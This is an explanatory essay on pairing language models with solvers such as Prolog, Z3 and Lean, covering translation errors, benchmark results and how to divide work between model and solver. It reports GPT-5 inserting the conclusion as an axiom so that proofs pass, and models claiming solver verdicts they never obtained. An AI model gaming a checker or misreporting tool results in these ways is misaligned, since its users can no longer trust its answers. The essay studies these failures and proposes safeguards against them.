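A few small changes to the fare program show how this happens. Prolog accepts each of them without complaint.

| Mistake | What the program contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A condition is missing | youth_card(X) :- student(X). | A 40-year-old student pays half fare |
| "And" becomes "or" | youth_card(X) :- student(X) ; under_26(X). | Every child pays half fare |
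| One person has two names | student(mira). under_26(ms_mira). | Mira pays no half fare |
| The question is wrong | half_fare(mira) instead of supplement(mira) | "True", when the answer is "false" |

In these cases, the solver's answer looks the same as when the translation is right. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) notes that standard parsers and theorem provers catch errors of grammar but not of meaning.

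*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the mistake in the last row. Five birds sit on a branch, and the question is which one is second from the left. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters translated all the clues correctly but wrote a query for the bird in position 1. The solver returned the cardinal, the correct answer to that query, but the second bird was the hawk.

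Many translation errors are omissions. Olausson and colleagues describe a problem in which everyone who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry reads *Walden*. GPT-4's formulas never stated that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that he gained knowledge. In another problem, GPT-4 translated "Nazi German politician" as a single symbol, so the prover could no longer derive that the man was German. Omissions like these usually lead the prover to label a provable statement "uncertain". On FOLIO, GPT-4 with the prover therefore identified fewer of the true and false conclusions than GPT-4 with written reasoning, but it was right more often when it answered "true" or "false". For an office that sends uncertain cases to a person, a wrong "uncertain" is better than a wrong "true" or "false".

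### Translation errors in 2025 and 2026

Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, tested how well models translate single sentences from natural language into first-order logic. They gave each model the vocabulary to use, such as "cat(x): x is a cat", and used the solver Z3 to check whether its formula was logically equivalent to a reference. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly translated 94% of 159 sentences from university logic exercises and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO. GPT-4o-mini got 84% and 73%.

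Brunello and colleagues inspected 302 FOLIO sentences that both models had got wrong on every attempt, and found that 93 had a faulty reference. Those 93 are about 6% of all the FOLIO sentences tested, so o3-mini's real accuracy on FOLIO may be as high as 86%. But supplying the vocabulary also made the task easier, since it prevents a model from using two names for one thing. Errors also accumulate across premises, so a model that translates 94% of sentences correctly would get all five premises of a problem right only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

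*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested two stronger reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on whole problems. The models translated 303 problems into Lean and tried to prove or refute each conclusion. When they were free to choose the answer and gave a definite one, it was right 94–98% of the time. The researchers suspected that models might distort a translation to make a proof succeed, but found little sign of this, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

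This changed when they split the work in two and told the model not to change the translation while it wrote the proof. GPT-5 added axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In the fare policy example, this would mean "proving" that Mira pays a supplement by adding the line supplement(mira) to the program.

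Simply comparing the two stages exposes such additions, but a mistake in the translation stage is harder to find. One premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both into the same formula, which made the proof trivial, and the language model that checked the translations did not flag the mistake.

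Real contracts are harder than either data set. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 610 examples based on real non-disclosure agreements. In each, the model had to write formulas and a program for Z3 to determine whether a clause implied a conclusion, contradicted it or did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong final answer in 25.5% of cases, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B in 39.7% and Llama 3.1 8B in 63.2%. Always choosing the most common label would be wrong about 52% of the time.

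These rates include programming errors as well as translation errors. Even after three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs were unusable, though none of Claude's were. The answers are also partly a matter of judgement, since two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of them. Translation errors were still common, and models added obligations that the contract did not contain, such as duties that continue after it ends.

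A chatbot asked to "use a solver" may not run one. In the same study, the models also had to give the solver's verdict on their own formulas, and some reported a result without running anything. GPT-OSS-120B reported a definite verdict where Z3 found the clause inconclusive in 15.3% of cases, and Qwen 2.5 did so in 52.5%. Claude's reported verdicts matched the annotators' more often than Z3's did (83.0% against 74.5%). Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to assumptions that the models never wrote into the formulas, which means a user could not check them.

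### Programs that keep track during the reasoning

Some systems let the model make the decisions and use a program only to keep a reliable record of what follows. The external memory for family-relationship puzzles was similar, except that its program also chose the rules. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* tests a lighter version on the board game Clue. Three cards, naming a suspect, a weapon and a room, are hidden in an envelope, and six players hold the other 18. When a player suggests a combination, the next player who holds one of its cards must show one privately. Everyone sees who could not respond and can infer that those players hold none of the suggested cards.

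GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played first with only their own written notes, and then with a table that a program updated after each event. The table marked each combination of card and possible holder "yes", "no" or "maybe". It also showed when a player had to hold at least one of three cards, and when only one solution was left.

| | Correct cards in the accusation: notes only | With table | Wrong deductions per game: notes only | With table |
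|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 96% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 100% | 2.4 | 0.1 |

A random accusation would get about 15% of the cards right, and the players with notes alone did only slightly better. They did this poorly even though, by the end of the game, they had seen nearly all 18 cards in the players' hands, including their own, which is enough to find the three hidden cards by elimination. Players with the table won after seeing fewer cards. This is a clear case of models that had the facts but did not keep track of what followed from them.

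The players were slow to act on the table's answer. Once it showed a single solution, GPT-4o-mini took an average of 11.1 turns to make the accusation that ended the game, and Gemini took 8.2, because both kept gathering evidence they did not need. The experiment is small, with 18 games and two lightweight models, and the table works only for Clue. Stronger models may need the table less.

SSR, a system by Wang, Wei and their co-authors, is more general and is designed to handle bad translations. The model translates the problem into formulas, and Z3 checks which answers are consistent with them. If the formulas contradict one another, SSR keeps the consistent subset with the highest model confidence. If more than one answer is possible, it searches for a single missing fact that would settle the answer and prompts the model to judge whether the text or common sense supports it. For Mira's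 supplement, that fact would be "Mira travels on a night train". If too much of the translation is malformed, SSR falls back on written reasoning.

The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy on 200 problems from each data set.

| Data set | Written reasoning | Logic-LM | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter | 87.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| FOLIO | 74.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| LogicalDeduction | 76.6 | 88.7 | 90.0 |

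The comparison is probably unfair to written reasoning, because the researchers limited output to 1,000 tokens and reasoning models often write many times that. Most of the gain over written reasoning comes from the solver itself, not from SSR's additions. On FOLIO, where the English is most natural, a solver added less than four points.

With Qwen 2.5 7B, such a system was more accurate when the solver produced the answer than when the fallback did. On ProofWriter, the solver handled 158 problems and got 94% right, while the fallback got 55% of the other 42. On FOLIO, the solver handled fewer than half of the problems and got 80% right, against 59% for the fallback. It therefore helps users to know which answers came from the solver, though one in five of its answers on FOLIO was wrong. Wang and colleagues trace most of SSR's failures to translation. Asking the model about missing facts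 is also risky, because a wrong yes adds an unsupported fact to an otherwise valid deduction.

### Long proofs that a computer has checked

Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies the steps of a proof, rejects the whole proof if one step fails.

In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs of famous open problems that pass this test. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate solutions to hard problems, along with a version for Lean. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

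Such proofs show that models can find very long valid deductions. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the model cannot have recalled a proof from its training data. The kernel has also verified each step, so the proof cannot rest on bad reasoning, as right answers sometimes did in the tests with Prolog programs.

Results obtained with a proof checker are weak evidence of how often a model is right when nothing checks its answer. Suppose that one in a thousand attempts at a theorem succeeds. Without a checker, a reader faces 999 bad proofs for each good one and can't easily tell them apart. If Lean checks the proofs, 10,000 independent attempts are almost certain (99.995%) to include a valid one, and Lean rejects the invalid ones.

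Checking each step helps even more. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, its chance of writing the whole proof without an error is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. If Lean checks every step and the model retries until one passes, it needs about 1,110 attempts in total. Lean also keeps each proved result available, so the model can use it hundreds of steps later without needing its derivation.

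In *Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science (September 2026) reported a search on this scale, in which about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. If all of them ran the whole time, that equals about 100 years of work by one agent. Readers also cannot tell from published proofs how many other problems the same systems tried and failed to solve.

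Lean can reject a bad step, but the model has to propose promising ones, and random attempts would not produce an original construction in any realistic number of tries. Finding a proof means selecting rules from an enormous number of options, and the 2026 proofs are good evidence that models have become very capable at this. ProLoNg tests almost the opposite ability, so a model can prove a famous conjecture and still fail on its long lists of simple rules. In ProLoNg, the model never has to choose between rules, but it must establish thousands of statements in a single attempt, without a checker to catch mistakes.

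### Whether the checker saw the right statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may mistranslate the original. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proving them. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search for definitions and see Lean's error messages, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements. Two language models that checked whether the translations kept the original meaning accepted only 57.7% of the 227. Human reviewers examined all 67 valid translations that the models had rejected, and a majority of reviewers agreed that 54 were wrong.

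One of the 67 concerned the claim that a set of matrices closed under multiplication and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The translation looks faithful, but the translated statement is false because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but does not contain the identity.

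Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 write more correct statements, but they also led to many of the bad translations. Without any tools, the model wrote 54 valid statements, of which the judges accepted 45 and rejected 9. With error messages, it wrote 203 valid statements, of which they accepted 127 and rejected 76.

Newer models are much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote valid Lean for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements without tools. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but a closer review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only four. This evidence is limited because the review covered only rejected translations, Opus 5.5 was assessing its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

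Zhang and colleagues explain why most of the rejections were false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and misses 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are justified, but if only 1% are bad, that share falls to 8%. Improving the translator therefore makes each rejection less likely to be justified, even if the judge stays the same.

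The statement of a famous conjecture is short and specialists will read it closely, so they will probably catch a mistranslation. The risk is greater with a company's fare policy or a tax code, because these consist almost entirely of premises, which no proof checker can verify.

### Dividing the work

If the rules are already formalized, as computer access permissions and payroll formulas often are, a solver is enough and there is no reason to let a language model do the deduction. A Prolog interpreter took half a second on the largest ProLoNg program, where most of the reasoning models were close to guessing. A language model can still help people phrase their questions or explain the result.

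Many organisations apply the same written policy to thousands of cases. It makes sense for them to translate the policy into a program once, check it and reuse it, instead of translating the policy again for each question. If a model mistranslates 1% of rules and errors are independent, its translation of a 60-rule manual has a 45% chance of containing at least one error. Correcting a saved translation fixes the error for every later case, whereas each new translation could introduce new errors. Testing the program on old cases with known outcomes would find some mistakes, as would testing it on deliberately awkward cases, such as a 40-year-old student.

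Language models can help review translations. According to *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), Gemma marked only about 3% of correct translations as wrong, so people could save time by checking just the ones it flags. But that rate does not measure how many errors the model misses, and Kim and colleagues' judge missed some. When there are only 60 rules, it is better to read them all.

After that, the model extracts the facts of each case, and these need checking too. If it records Mira's age wrongly, the solver will apply correct rules to a wrong fact. A form that shows Mira the recorded facts before the decision would catch many such errors with little effort. Having the model write a new program for each case is less safe, since in RuleArena code removed the arithmetic errors but still added fees that should not be combined.

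A solver cannot use terms such as "reasonably necessary" until someone decides whether they apply. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle an undecided case, and that a lawyer then rule only on those assumptions. This would limit what the lawyer has to decide and make that decision visible.

For a one-off, low-stakes question that needs a few rules, a current reasoning model with the text in its prompt may be good enough, and translating the rules for a solver might introduce more errors than it prevents. A solver becomes more worthwhile as the number of steps grows and mistakes become more serious.

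The program that runs the solver should always record the solver's output directly, since a model may report a verdict that the solver never gave. When the model writes proofs, Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, which would expose axioms like those GPT-5 added. An agent also has to act on the solver's verdict, which the Clue players were slow to do. An airline could let its software issue a refund only when the solver has derived that the customer is entitled to one. The agent could still misstate the policy in conversation, as Air Canada's chatbot did, so the airline should also take the wording of any promise from the solver's result.
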